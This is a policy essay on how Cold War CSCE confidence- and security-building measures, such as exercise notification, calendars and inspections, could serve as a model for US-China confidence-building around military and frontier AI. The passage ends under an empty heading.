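# CSCE Confidence- and Security-Building Measures as a Template for AI Confidence-Building

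## The Helsinki and Stockholm measures and the danger they addressed

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a negotiation between the two Cold War blocs and the European countries that belonged to neither. It opened in Helsinki in July 1973. The 35 participating states were the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. In August 1975 they signed the Helsinki Final Act, a long document on security, trade, science and human contacts. In a few paragraphs on military exercises, they undertook to tell one another in advance about their largest manoeuvres. At Stockholm in 1986 the same 35 states made this notice obligatory and gave each other the right to send inspectors. The Vienna Document, which states last revised in 2011, succeeded the Stockholm text in 1990. In 1995 the CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

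Analysts now cite these rules as a model for rival AI powers, especially the United States and China, which also watch each other's preparations without being sure of the intent behind them.

The idea of a conference came from Moscow. In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a European security treaty that would have fixed the status quo on the continent and left the United States as only an observer (U.S. Department of State, *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). NATO governments eventually agreed to talk, on conditions that included full participation for the United States and Canada and the inclusion of human rights on the agenda. Neither superpower was keen on the military measures. Darilek (1998) writes in *East–West Confidence-Building* that the neutral and non-aligned states pushed for them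 because the two alliances had shut them out of separate talks on troop cuts and they wanted more from the CSCE than declarations of principle.

### What an exercise can hide

An army on exercise does much of what an army does before it attacks. It calls up reservists, fills the roads with vehicles and concentrates in the field. A government can therefore use an exercise to conceal an invasion, or to frighten a neighbour without invading. Even if it intends neither, the neighbour may suspect one or the other and react. In *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues (1986) reviewed the publicly stated American and NATO aims for the measures and concluded that they amounted to reducing much the same dangers: intimidation, misunderstanding and surprise attack.

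Europeans had seen how this worked in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Communist leader Alexander Dubček was loosening the party's hold on the country, which alarmed Moscow. In June the Soviet Union began a series of Warsaw Pact exercises. *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, the CIA's later history of the crisis, concludes that they served to mask a build-up of forces. The first exercise, Šumava, took place partly on Czechoslovak soil. In mid-June the CIA (1968) reported that no Soviet combat troops would enter the country for it, and that the Czechoslovak defence ministry was issuing repeated statements to calm fears of an intervention. By the end of June a second CIA (1968) report said that Soviet combat troops, armour and tactical aircraft were in Czechoslovakia for a hastily scheduled exercise. Czechoslovak officials then declared the manoeuvres over. The Warsaw Pact command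 took another 11 days to say the same, and the N.Z. Press Association's *PACT EXERCISES No Date For End Of Withdrawal* reported from Prague that nobody had given a date by which the last Soviet soldiers would leave.

A supply exercise followed from 23 July to 10 August. The Soviet Union used it as cover to recall reservists, requisition civilian lorries and mobilise forces from Latvia to Ukraine. An air-defence exercise ran from 11 to 20 August. The invasion began in the early hours of 21 August.

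Western intelligence had seen a great deal of this but had no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was applying pressure or preparing to invade. In May the CIA took the movement of Soviet troops in Poland towards the Czechoslovak border for sabre-rattling. The Czech military historian Daniel Povolný, in Radio Prague International's *It still impacts Czech opinion on Russia*, believes it was a first attempt at the invasion, with at least nine divisions massed on the border in the guise of an exercise. In August most American analysts still expected restraint. They had some excuse, because by the CIA's account the Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until 18 August. A rule that states must announce exercises cannot reveal a decision that a government has yet to make, but it can make it harder to keep an invasion force in the field for weeks under the name of training. No such rule existed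 in 1968. Czechoslovakia was also Moscow's own ally, so a measure that applied only between the blocs would not have helped it. The CSCE's measures applied between all 35 states.

### Confidence-building and arms control

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that makes a state's activities or intentions clearer to a rival without limiting its weapons. Examples include announcing a military exercise and inviting foreign officers to watch it. Arms control in the ordinary sense caps or cuts the forces themselves. Darilek distinguishes the two by purpose. The Helsinki measures aimed at openness and left forces unchanged, on the theory that secrecy breeds suspicion, which makes war by miscalculation more likely.

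The term "confidence- and security-building measure" (CSBM) dates from a CSCE meeting in Madrid that ended in 1983. The meeting required the next round of measures to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable, and applicable to the whole of Europe, including the Soviet Union as far as the Ural Mountains. "Politically binding" meant that governments accepted the measures as an obligation, although no court could enforce them as a treaty. The added word "security" signalled that courtesies between armies were no longer enough. Darilek links the change to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and to the large exercises the Soviet Union staged near Poland's borders in 1981 to intimidate the reform movement there, when the Helsinki measures were already in force.

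The line between confidence-building and arms control is less clear than the definitions suggest. James Macintosh, in Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues' *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (1984), complained that the literature used "confidence-building" so loosely that it was rarely clear what anyone meant. Soviet and East European writers stretched it to cover nearly any treaty, talks or cultural exchange, while many in the West meant only the short list of measures from Helsinki. Macintosh defined confidence-building measures by their function, and so counted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a landmark of arms control, as one. The Stockholm Document also crosses the line in one place, by forbidding exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless the state has forecast them two calendar years earlier. That rule limits what an army may do, as well as what it may keep secret.

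### How an announcement reassures

Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian scholar and later minister, gave the most useful explanation of why it can calm a state to hear that a rival is about to put 15,000 soldiers into the field. In a 1983 definition that Macintosh quotes, Holst wrote that CBMs could help states recognise the "normal" pattern of military activity, which makes significant deviations easier to see.

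Suppose a government lists an exercise in the calendar it sends the other states each November, and six weeks before the start it confirms the dates, the area, and the numbers of troops and tanks. When its neighbours' satellites and attachés report columns of armour on the expected roads in the expected week, the reports match the announcement and nobody needs to put forces on alert. After several years, the neighbours have a record of how often that army exercises in peacetime, where, and on what scale. If 30,000 troops then gather in a district that appears in no calendar, the neighbours know that this is not one of the usual exercises. They can ask to inspect, and they can ask for an explanation, which the Stockholm Document entitles them to receive promptly. A harmless mistake is easier to explain than preparations for an attack, and a refusal to explain is also informative.

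So the announcement is useful mostly when nothing is wrong, because it helps establish a normal pattern that makes exceptions easier to notice.

Darilek applies the same logic to the attacker and finds a double bind. An attacker who obeys the rules has to announce its activities, host observers and admit inspectors, any of which may expose the plan or slow it down. An attacker who breaks them loses surprise, because the breach is itself a warning. This was never tested, but in the 1980s some Western critics thought a determined attacker could get around the rules by keeping its forces within the announced limits and accepting an inspection or two before striking. Others thought the risk of chance detection was too high for any sane planner to accept.

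In an earlier article with Karen Melander, which Macintosh also quotes, Holst called the measures a minor supplement to intelligence collection, given how much satellites could already show. Their value lay in showing a government's willingness to give notice. Satellites could photograph an army without its government's consent, but a notification arrived only if the government chose to send it, and its rivals could notice if it stopped.

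This theory faced two doubts from the start. The first was that the measures could create false confidence. An attacker might follow the rules to put its victim at ease, announcing an exercise and inviting foreign officers to it, and then turn the exercise into an invasion. Darilek concedes that the Helsinki measures had no safeguard against this, and the inspections agreed at Stockholm were largely an attempt to provide one. Macintosh raised a more fundamental doubt, pointing out that most writers assumed that more information about a rival reduces suspicion of it, and hardly any explained how. People who already expect the worst can interpret new facts to fit that expectation, so a notification of 25,000 troops may seem frank to one government and threatening to another. Holst's version of the theory withstands this criticism better than vaguer accounts of trust because it depends so little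 on anyone's feelings. A defence ministry that believes nothing its rival tells it can still compare the calendar of announced exercises with satellite pictures.

### What changed between 1975 and 1986

The military part of the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) fills barely a page and states that notification "rests upon a voluntary basis". The Stockholm Document has more than a hundred numbered paragraphs.

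| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 21 days or more; for exercises arranged later, the earliest opportunity | 42 days or more; for alerts sprung on the troops themselves, notice when they start |
| Troop threshold | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops |
| Observers | Voluntary invitations, on terms set by the host | Compulsory invitations to all other states from 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and drops) |
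| Inspection | None | On the ground, from the air or both, with no right of refusal; a state need accept no more than three a year |
| Zone | Europe, but only a strip 250 km deep inside states that extend beyond it | The whole of Europe, to the Urals |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding from 1 January 1987 |

The row on zone matters because the 250-kilometre strip, which in practice applied to the Soviet Union, left most of European Russia outside the rules. Moscow could assemble an army there without telling anyone. Extending the zone to the Urals brought that area under the rules.

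Inspection was the other large change. Under the Final Act, a state that doubted a notification could only look harder with its own satellites. From 1987 it could name an area in another state's territory and send a team of up to four people across the border within 36 hours. The Soviet Union accepted this only in late summer 1986, after more than two years of negotiation. One weakness remained in the text, which required no advance notice of a large alert if the troops taking part had no warning either. Darilek observed that a government could still stage such an alert in a crisis to intimidate a neighbour.

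### Two dangers in AI

Proposals to borrow from this history began with military uses of AI. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) suggested Cold War CBMs as one model for managing the risks. Horowitz and Scharre (2021) set out those risks at length in *AI and International Stability*, written for the Center for a New American Security, and matched possible measures to them. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) reported on a workshop convened by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, and shifted the focus from weapons to general-purpose AI models, most of which private companies build. Puscas (2024), writing for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, asked governments in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* which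 measures they could accept, and noted that many had called for CBMs but few had discussed what these might contain. Miotto (2025), an analyst at the OSCE, gave the closest reading of the CSCE texts in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, searching the current rules for provisions that states could adapt. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argued that the AI dialogue and incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 are CBMs rather than arms control, because they don't restrain either side's development.

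Writers do not use the terms "CBM" and "CSBM" consistently. Lonergan defines CBMs as voluntary and non-binding, which fits Helsinki in 1975 far better than Stockholm in 1986, while Miotto uses "CSBM" for measures that states would adopt voluntarily. It therefore matters whether a writer who invokes the European precedent means the looser Helsinki version or the stricter Stockholm one.

Shoker and colleagues focus on foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many different tasks. A training run is the computation that produces such a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. It is the closest thing the field has to a troop headcount, because it roughly measures the size of an undertaking but gives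 very little indication of its purpose.

The first danger is that one government misreads its rival's activity as preparation for a decisive advantage. Lonergan quotes President Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a leader who believes that has reason to view a rival's huge training run or new fleet of AI-guided drones much as NATO viewed divisions gathering in East Germany. That leader may respond by rushing. Horowitz and Scharre describe how a military that expects its competitor to field a system first may cut short its own testing and deploy something unsafe, which gives the competitor reason to do the same. They add that rivals may find military strength harder to judge as more of it depends on software, though they acknowledge that AI could also improve intelligence-gathering enough to make it easier.

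Here an announcement would work roughly as it did in Europe, by helping states tell routine activity from exceptional activity. Miotto gives the example of a state that stations a drone with AI navigation along its border. He argues that the neighbour will care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it marks a change of posture, questions that an exchange of information can address. Foundation models are harder to cover this way. A general knows what two armoured divisions can do, but Shoker and colleagues point out that developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so even an honest notice of a training run leaves out what a rival would most like to know.

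The second danger is that a malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. Armed forces already fly drones in disputed areas. A human pilot with vague orders to defend a claim without starting a war can use judgement, but Horowitz and Scharre note that an autonomous system follows its programming even where its commander would have wanted something else. The other side may be unable to tell whether a drone crossed a line because of a fault or on orders.

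Shoker and colleagues, drawing on work by Horowitz and Kahn, distinguish three cases that a government on the receiving end would have trouble telling apart. In an accident, the system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, the system works, but leaders or operators use it badly and make a crisis worse. Unintentional conflict arises when nobody can predict an algorithm's behaviour well enough to use it for clear signals. An analysis in Lawfare adds that a state can lie about its purposes more easily when the technology offers little evidence of planned wrongdoing, so other states may not believe a government that truthfully calls an incident an accident.

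An event of this kind is an AI incident, meaning a failure, theft, misuse or unintended action of an AI system that has serious effects. States have not yet agreed on a definition. The Helsinki and Stockholm texts are less useful for this danger than their admirers sometimes imply, because they cover activities that a government plans and can therefore announce. A government cannot give 42 days' notice of a malfunction. The closer Cold War precedent is a 1971 American-Soviet agreement, under which each side promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained nuclear detonation.

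## Choosing the parties and how binding the commitment is

The 35 states at Stockholm negotiated for 32 months and spent the first 18 arguing mainly about what sort of agreement to make. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted declarations of principle, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO wanted duties that another government could check. Anyone drafting rules for AI has to make the same choice, and also decide which states the rules should bind and whether they should bind companies too.

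### The Madrid mandate

The terms of the conference already favoured NATO in this argument. Diplomats had settled them at the CSCE's Madrid meeting, from November 1980 to September 1983. The idea of a separate conference on military security came from France, and other Western governments were wary of it. Lundin (2019), drawing on his experience as a Swedish diplomat, writes in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* that most of them saw security talks in the CSCE as a Soviet interest, a way of securing the borders drawn after 1945.

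The mandate's four tests gave negotiators grounds for rejecting proposals. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first fails the test of verifiability, because nobody can check it until a state breaks it. Exchange visits between officers, which governments had included among the Helsinki measures, hardly meet the test of military significance.

The requirement to cover the whole of Europe settled the zone before the conference opened, extending it from the 250-kilometre strip of Soviet territory to the Urals. The United States made no matching concession of territory. It took on duties for its troops in West Germany, but exercises in the United States fell outside the zone. Moscow got the conference itself, with "disarmament" in its title, although several delegations made sure that disarmament would wait for a second stage that might never come. The United States and China could not set up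 a similar zone in a third place, because much of what each wants to know concerns laboratories and data centres on the other's soil.

### What each side asked for and got

NATO proposed six measures in January 1984, a week after the Stockholm conference opened. The U.S. Department of State's history and the text of the agreement show what happened to them.

| NATO's proposal, January 1984 | Stockholm Document, September 1986 |
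|---|---|
| Exchange of data on the organisation and location of forces | Absent |
| Annual forecasts of notifiable activities | Adopted |
| 45 days' notice, at much lower thresholds than Helsinki's | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers at every notified activity | Observers from 17,000 troops |
| On-site inspection | Adopted |
| Better means of communication | Written notices through diplomatic channels |

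The missing first item mattered because it would have given governments a record of each division's peacetime base as well as its exercises, so that they could notice an unannounced move. States eventually agreed to exchange military information every year, and Miotto lists this exchange among the provisions of the current Vienna Document.

Soviet resistance to openness had a military reason. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, tried to persuade Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the general staff, that notification would serve Moscow by exposing NATO's aggressive plans. Grinevsky, whom Lundin quotes, recalled that Ogarkov responded by unfolding a map of recent Warsaw Pact manoeuvres. Five arrows ran into West Germany, and shading along the frontier marked where the Soviet side would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov explained that the army was training to attack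 first and so could not accept compulsory notification.

The United States also refused to disclose some military activity. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, led calls for notice of naval movements, but Washington rejected them because it wanted its fleets in the Mediterranean and the North Sea to stay unpredictable. Both superpowers praised predictability in general but exempted the forces they relied on most.

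The dispute over declarations ended in stages. A procedural deal in 1985 limited the talks to measures that seemed militarily significant and verifiable, which excluded no-first-use pledges and nuclear-weapon-free zones. Working groups formed at the end of that year, and the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev gave them a political push. In 1986 the new Soviet leadership ordered its reluctant generals to accept the measures, including inspection. The mandate required the conference to finish on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the text on 22 September.

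Moscow still got its declaration, in the form of nineteen paragraphs on refraining from force that come before the first practical measure. The West influenced these paragraphs too. One of them commits every state to refrain from force against any other, whatever its political system and whether or not the two are allies. That contradicted the Brezhnev doctrine, Moscow's claim to a right to intervene in socialist countries, which it had used to justify invading Czechoslovakia.

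### The go-betweens

In the early months, delegates from the two blocs could barely talk to each other outside the formal sessions. Lundin writes that Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland did most of the work of bringing them together and helped set up direct contacts between the Americans and the Soviets. Yugoslavia, the best-known of the non-aligned states, took little interest in the measures or in openness generally.

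The neutral states drafted proposals as well as mediating. Lundin toured the participating states with a matrix that would have let governments hold larger exercises if they announced them earlier. Western governments rejected it because they wanted to keep holding large alerts without warning. The final text has a simpler rule of the same kind, which requires governments to forecast exercises of more than 40,000 troops a year ahead.

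Sweden's roles as host and mediator are hard to separate. Its prime minister, Olof Palme, addressed the delegates on the opening day, and its foreign minister addressed them on the last. On the main dispute, Sweden supported NATO in refusing to negotiate over declaratory measures, even though Palme had proposed a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons in Central Europe in 1982. Several neutral states backed the demand for concrete duties, so it was no longer only NATO's position.

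These countries also had armies to protect, and they worried that new rules would restrict their preparations for defence. According to NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979), Switzerland had already announced that, for security reasons, it would not give notice of its smaller manoeuvres. Unlike a mediator with nothing at stake, one that has to live under the rules has a motive to keep them workable.

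The talks on cutting forces that opened in 1989 included fewer states than Stockholm had, because only the 23 members of the two alliances took part. Lundin counts the exclusion of Yugoslavia among the drawbacks, since large-scale conventional war broke out there soon afterwards.

### An earlier transfer to software

The OSCE has already tried confidence-building in a field where the dangerous capability is mostly software. Its 57 states adopted eleven cyber CBMs in 2013 and five more in 2016. The measures are non-binding, but every state made a political commitment to adhere to them, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*.

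Most of the opening measures in the OSCE's consolidated decision (2016) contain the word "voluntarily". The first is for states to share their views of cyber threats, with each deciding how much to disclose. The third is for them to consult one another when an incident might cause political or military tension. Others are for governments to name contact points, maintain a communication network and have laws that let their police forces exchange information quickly. The measures added in 2016 cover protecting critical infrastructure, reporting software vulnerabilities and working with private companies.

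Uptake has been highest for measures that require one specific, easy step. An OSCE official reported that 98% of the states had named at least one policy or technical contact, making this the most fully implemented of the sixteen measures. The OSCE also regularly checks whether the network works. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, found, however, that only some of the states regularly use the communication network to share threat information. For several of the looser measures, she could not easily tell whether a government was carrying out its commitment or doing what it would have done anyway.

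The consultation measure is the closest to what people want for AI. Germany and Switzerland volunteered to develop it and wrote procedures for requesting information after an incident, which states rehearsed in tabletop exercises in 2024 and 2025. No state has used the measure in a real case, but Pleil classes it as widely implemented because of the exercises. That seems generous for a crisis procedure that was twelve years old when she wrote and had been available throughout Russia's war against Ukraine. The exercises show that officials can follow the steps, but it is still unknown whether a government would use them to ask a rival for an explanation, or would answer such a request honestly.

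In 2017 the states decided to add no more measures for the time being and concentrate on the ones they had. None of the sixteen measures has a verification mechanism. Pleil attributes this partly to a lack of political will and partly to the nature of cyber capabilities. Malware can be copied in seconds, defenders use many of the same tools as attackers, and an inspector with enough access to count a state's capabilities would also discover its weaknesses.

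Miotto draws on research into cyber forces to sort the possible measures by who would accept them. Even rivals are likely to exchange information on doctrine and how they organise their forces. They are unlikely to let each other watch cyber exercises, although friendly states might. He expects the same pattern in AI, with governments more willing to describe their budgets and plans than to open their software. Among the less friendly states, Russia welcomed the 2016 measures, and its Foreign Ministry singled out two features that reflected its own approach, their voluntary nature and the key role they gave to states.

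### Where an AI agreement could sit

Governments can choose from four main forms. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, tracks most of the multilateral efforts. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) covers the state of the talks up to early 2025.

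| Form | The United States and China | Standing in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral arrangement | Both take part | Common ground in 2024 on human control of nuclear command; a dialogue and an incident channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Regional body (OSCE) | The United States is a member, China is not | Formal talks on military AI from 2019 to 2021, no measures |
| UN General Assembly | In December 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI; China neither opposed it nor abstained | Adopted by 167 votes to 5, with three days of informal exchanges planned for June 2026 |
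| Summit declarations | China signed the Paris AI summit statement of February 2025, the United States did not | 62 states signed at Paris; over 60 endorsed a 2024 "Blueprint for Action" on military AI |

A bilateral arrangement has the advantage of including the two states whose rivalry matters most, but it lacks the outside confirmation that the CSCE provided. A Stockholm notification went to all 34 other states, including neutrals with no reason to cover for either bloc, so many states could confirm it if a government skipped one. With only two parties, no third state could confirm one side's accusation against the other.

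In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged states to develop regional confidence-building measures for military AI, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are in different regions. OSCE states discussed whether to update the Vienna Document for AI, but Miotto thinks an amendment is unlikely because the war in Ukraine has destroyed so much trust. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, includes both the United States and China and has its own cyber confidence-building measures. Pleil found that it carries them out mainly through workshops.

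The UN includes nearly every state and moves slowly. Thirty-one member states submitted views for Guterres's report on military AI, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. The UN also keeps military and civilian AI separate. Its new scientific panel of 40 experts and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are limited to non-military uses, and the United States rejected the dialogue. A general-purpose model used both to write office software and to help plan air strikes would fall partly under each track, and neither track would cover all its uses.

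Declarations are the easiest commitments to sign, but they raise the same problem that delayed the Stockholm negotiations. Romansky sees a wide gap between the principles that governments endorse, such as accountability and human responsibility, and any practical means of applying them. A state cannot observe whether a rival's army is being accountable. Support for broad principles also shifts when governments change. The United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration.

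The Netherlands and South Korea have begun to act as intermediaries, as the neutral states did in the CSCE. They launched the summit series that produced the 2024 blueprint, and they sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. But both are American allies, so Beijing has less reason to trust them than Moscow had to trust Finland or Austria.

### When companies hold the information

A CSCE government reported on an army it commanded. Its own staff planned the exercises, so it knew how many troops would take part, and it could order a delay if the agreed notice period required one. Ogarkov objected fiercely to notification, but he was a subordinate, and two years later the political leadership could impose the policy he had resisted.

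Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, comes largely from private companies. Romansky points out that this makes it harder to judge how advanced any state is, and that the same system may serve civilian and military purposes. Without a law or contract that obliges companies to report, a government may not know that a large training run is under way in its own country, and it cannot promise a rival information that it does not have. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure would reveal its plans to competitors as well as to the foreign government.

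If a Soviet notification had understated the number of tanks, the Soviet government would have been lying, but an AI company could give its government a false figure that the government then passes on in good faith. The rival cannot tell who was responsible and may well assume the government lied.

One option is to make the companies themselves parties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments meant to help developers comply with EU law, is a partial precedent. It directs developers of the riskiest models to assess, among other things, whether people could lose control of them. Bruun and colleagues report that by January 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, and xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company had endorsed any of it, so the code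 does not link the United States and China. Companies also cannot promise how an army will use what they sell to it.

But companies can sometimes be more open than governments. System cards are documents that describe a model's intended uses and limitations. Miotto doubts that states would publish them for their military AI, because the cards could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. A foreign government can read such a document without any agreement, but the company decides what it includes and can stop publishing at any time.

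The other answer is to keep governments as the parties and make them responsible for what happens on their territory. Paragraph 30 of the Stockholm Document could serve as a model. It requires the host state to give notice of an exercise on its soil even if none of its own forces take part, and other participating states must also give notice when their own involvement reaches the threshold. Under a similar rule for AI, the government of the country where a data centre stands would report a large training run there, whoever owned the chips. If an American company trained a model abroad, the host and the United States might both have to give notice, which would make it harder to escape the rule by moving the work.

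The analogy is limited because a host government in 1986 was dealing with another state's army, which had obligations under the same agreement. A company has no such obligations unless domestic law creates them, so this version requires each party to pass a reporting law before it can keep its commitment. It also relies on governments to check what their companies tell them, at least well enough to notice a large omission.

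Most of this difficulty disappears for AI that armed forces have already bought and deployed. The defence ministry knows what it has bought, commands the units that use it and can answer questions about them. Miotto's suggestions mostly concern this kind of AI. He wants states to exchange information on their AI budgets, procurement and any new doctrine for using the systems. An agreement limited to military deployment could follow the CSCE model fairly closely, but it would leave out the training of general-purpose models, which is one of the main sources of fear about a sudden advantage.

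### Whether to start with voluntary measures

The Helsinki record gives some support for starting with non-binding commitments. The Final Act's central measure was formally voluntary but firmly worded, stating that states "will notify" manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. NATO's study from early 1979 counted 13 such manoeuvres by NATO members, nine by Warsaw Pact states and one by Switzerland, and found that governments had notified all of them. The study was confidential and NATO had little reason to flatter the Warsaw Pact, but it covers less than four years.

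By contrast, no state had used a second measure in the same document, which said states "may at their own discretion" notify others of major troop movements outside exercises. Both measures had the same legal status, but only the first was a plain commitment with a number attached. The cyber measures show a similar pattern. Nearly every state has named a contact, while the response to broader requests to share information has been patchier.

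Starting this way makes most sense where governments do not yet know what they could check. Lundin recalls that verification forced the Stockholm negotiators to adapt their definitions to what outsiders could observe. States have no agreed definition of an AI incident, and experts disagree about how far anyone can test military AI systems, so a strict duty written today might be unenforceable or measure the wrong thing. A strict duty could also keep some states out. Romansky describes governments that will not restrict themselves while their rivals remain free, and Russia's endorsement of the cyber measures suggests that a voluntary text can bring in a state that would reject a stricter one.

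The main risk of starting with voluntary measures is that they stay voluntary. Governments can cite them as proof of good behaviour while revealing very little. Lundin recalls that under the voluntary Helsinki rules, hosts fed foreign observers well but told them almost nothing. The cyber measures have remained voluntary since 2013. Europe took eleven years to move from voluntary to obligatory notice, and the change required a new leadership in Moscow, which nobody could have planned for.

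The states at Helsinki planned for part of this by agreeing to hold follow-up meetings, where they would review what everyone had done and consider new proposals. The first, at Belgrade, went badly. In NATO's account, it was like two conferences in the same room, with Western delegates going through the military measures one by one while the East Europeans talked about détente. The second, at Madrid, produced the four tests. A voluntary AI agreement could also provide for follow-up meetings, with a fixed date for review and, if the parties can agree on them, the tests that the next version would have to pass.

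## Deciding what must be announced in advance

A government's promise to announce its military activities means little unless it specifies what will be counted, how large a total requires notice, how early the notice must arrive and what it must contain. The CSCE states agreed on these points in 1975 and adopted much stricter terms in 1986. The AI proposals discussed below name things worth announcing, such as large training runs, but don't specify size thresholds or notice periods.

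### Which forces count

The Helsinki rule applied to manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, including amphibious and airborne troops. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) lowered the threshold to 13,000, including support troops, and added an alternative threshold of 300 battle tanks so that an armoured force with few infantry would also qualify. Amphibious landings and parachute drops became notifiable at 3,000 troops. A government also had to describe the air force's part in a notifiable exercise if it expected 200 or more sorties, although air activity alone never required notice.

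States had to announce an activity only if the troops formed a division, or at least two brigades or regiments. An exercise also had to take place under a single operational command. Very large troop movements could therefore go unannounced, as Blackwill and Legro (1989) show in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*. Twice a year the Soviet Union rotated conscripts through its garrisons in Eastern Europe, moving some 125,000 soldiers, about three times as many as NATO's largest reinforcement exercises. Moscow did not have to announce the rotation because the recruits travelled without equipment and outside formed units. The United States did have to announce REFORGER, an exercise in which it sent one or two divisions to West Germany, because those troops arrived in units and then assembled. The Soviet rotation still worried Western governments because Moscow could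 have used it to build up its forces by keeping the outgoing soldiers in place, and outsiders could not always tell quickly whether they had left.

The 13,000-troop threshold also affected the two alliances differently. A Soviet division had between 11,500 and 12,500 soldiers, so it could exercise at full strength without an announcement unless it brought at least 300 tanks. Notifiable exercises by a single NATO country were most often also at division level, but involved 13,000 to 25,000 troops.

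The Final Act let each government decide whether to announce large troop movements that were not part of an exercise. At Stockholm, the states made it compulsory to announce forces arriving from outside the zone or concentrating inside it, at the same threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A government that massed two divisions near a border now had to notify the other states even if it did not call the move an exercise.

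### How early, and in how much detail

On 6 June 1984, the Soviet Union announced that an exercise of 60,000 troops would begin on 28 June in the southern Baltic, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, according to the British parliament's official record (Hansard, 1984). This was 22 days' notice, one more than the Helsinki rule required. The Stockholm rule would have required 42 days' notice, by 17 May, and the other governments would already have known about the exercise from the calendar circulated the previous year.

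By 15 November, each state sends the others its calendar of every notifiable activity planned for the following year, with the purpose, area, duration, expected number of troops and divisions taking part. Because plans can change, the state gives a 14-day window for the start of each activity. One of the first entries for 1988 in SIPRI's (1988) compilation was Caravan Guard 88, a 13-day exercise in West Germany with 61,000 American and 5,200 Canadian troops. It was due to start between 9 and 22 February, and the planners defined its area by naming towns from Neuwied to Worms.

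The notice that states send 42 days ahead under the Stockholm rules is far more detailed than the one the CSCE states agreed in 1975. The earlier notice had to give only a manoeuvre's name and general purpose, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the approximate dates. Under the Stockholm rules, states must report how many troops, divisions and tanks each state is sending, and the number of heavy guns, rocket launchers, helicopters and planned sorties. They must also give the dates, coordinates and tactical purpose of each phase, from the first transfers to the final recovery phase. With that information, a neighbour can check whether a division that should be going home has stayed in place.

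Blackwill and Legro, two outside researchers who drew most of their data from these published notices, found that exercises on both sides usually lasted between four and twelve days. The rare Warsaw Pact exercises that lasted longer had coincided with political turmoil or Soviet intervention in Eastern Europe. Of the 37 notified exercises NATO held in West Germany between 1980 and 1988, 34 took place in the usual season of September and October. Holst thought announcements would reveal this kind of normal pattern.

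Suppose a division with 18,000 troops and 320 tanks starts an exercise on 1 June 1988. The Helsinki rule does not apply, because the exercise involves fewer than 25,000 troops, and neighbours may not learn of it until they see vehicles on the roads. Under the Stockholm rules, the exercise exceeds both the troop and tank thresholds. The government must list it in the calendar by 15 November 1987, 199 days ahead, with a start window such as 25 May to 7 June. It must send the full notice by 20 April 1988 and, because of the exercise's size, must also invite observers. If the planners cut the force to 12,500 troops and 290 tanks, none of these duties applies.

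A state may not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it has listed the exercise in the calendar. It must also submit a preliminary forecast of any exercise that size a year before the calendar, and without that forecast it may not hold an exercise with more than 75,000 troops. A government that decided on 16 November 1987 to exercise with 50,000 troops had just missed the calendar for 1988, so it had to wait until January 1989. With 80,000 troops, it had to wait until January 1990. These delays make it harder to use a huge exercise to threaten a neighbour in the middle of a crisis. The states promised only to keep smaller exercises that are missing from the calendar "as few as possible".

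Even an honest forecast could be far off. In December 1986 the United States forecast that Certain Challenge, an exercise in West Germany planned for September 1988, would involve 60,000 to 75,000 troops. The calendar for 1988 put the figure at about 97,000, and 128,500 took part. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia did complain, but about West Germany's failure to submit a two-year forecast of its own. SIPRI (1989) judged that West Germany did not have to submit one because its contingent was below 40,000. The Stockholm text required the United States to make a forecast but set no margin of error for it.

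### What governments announced

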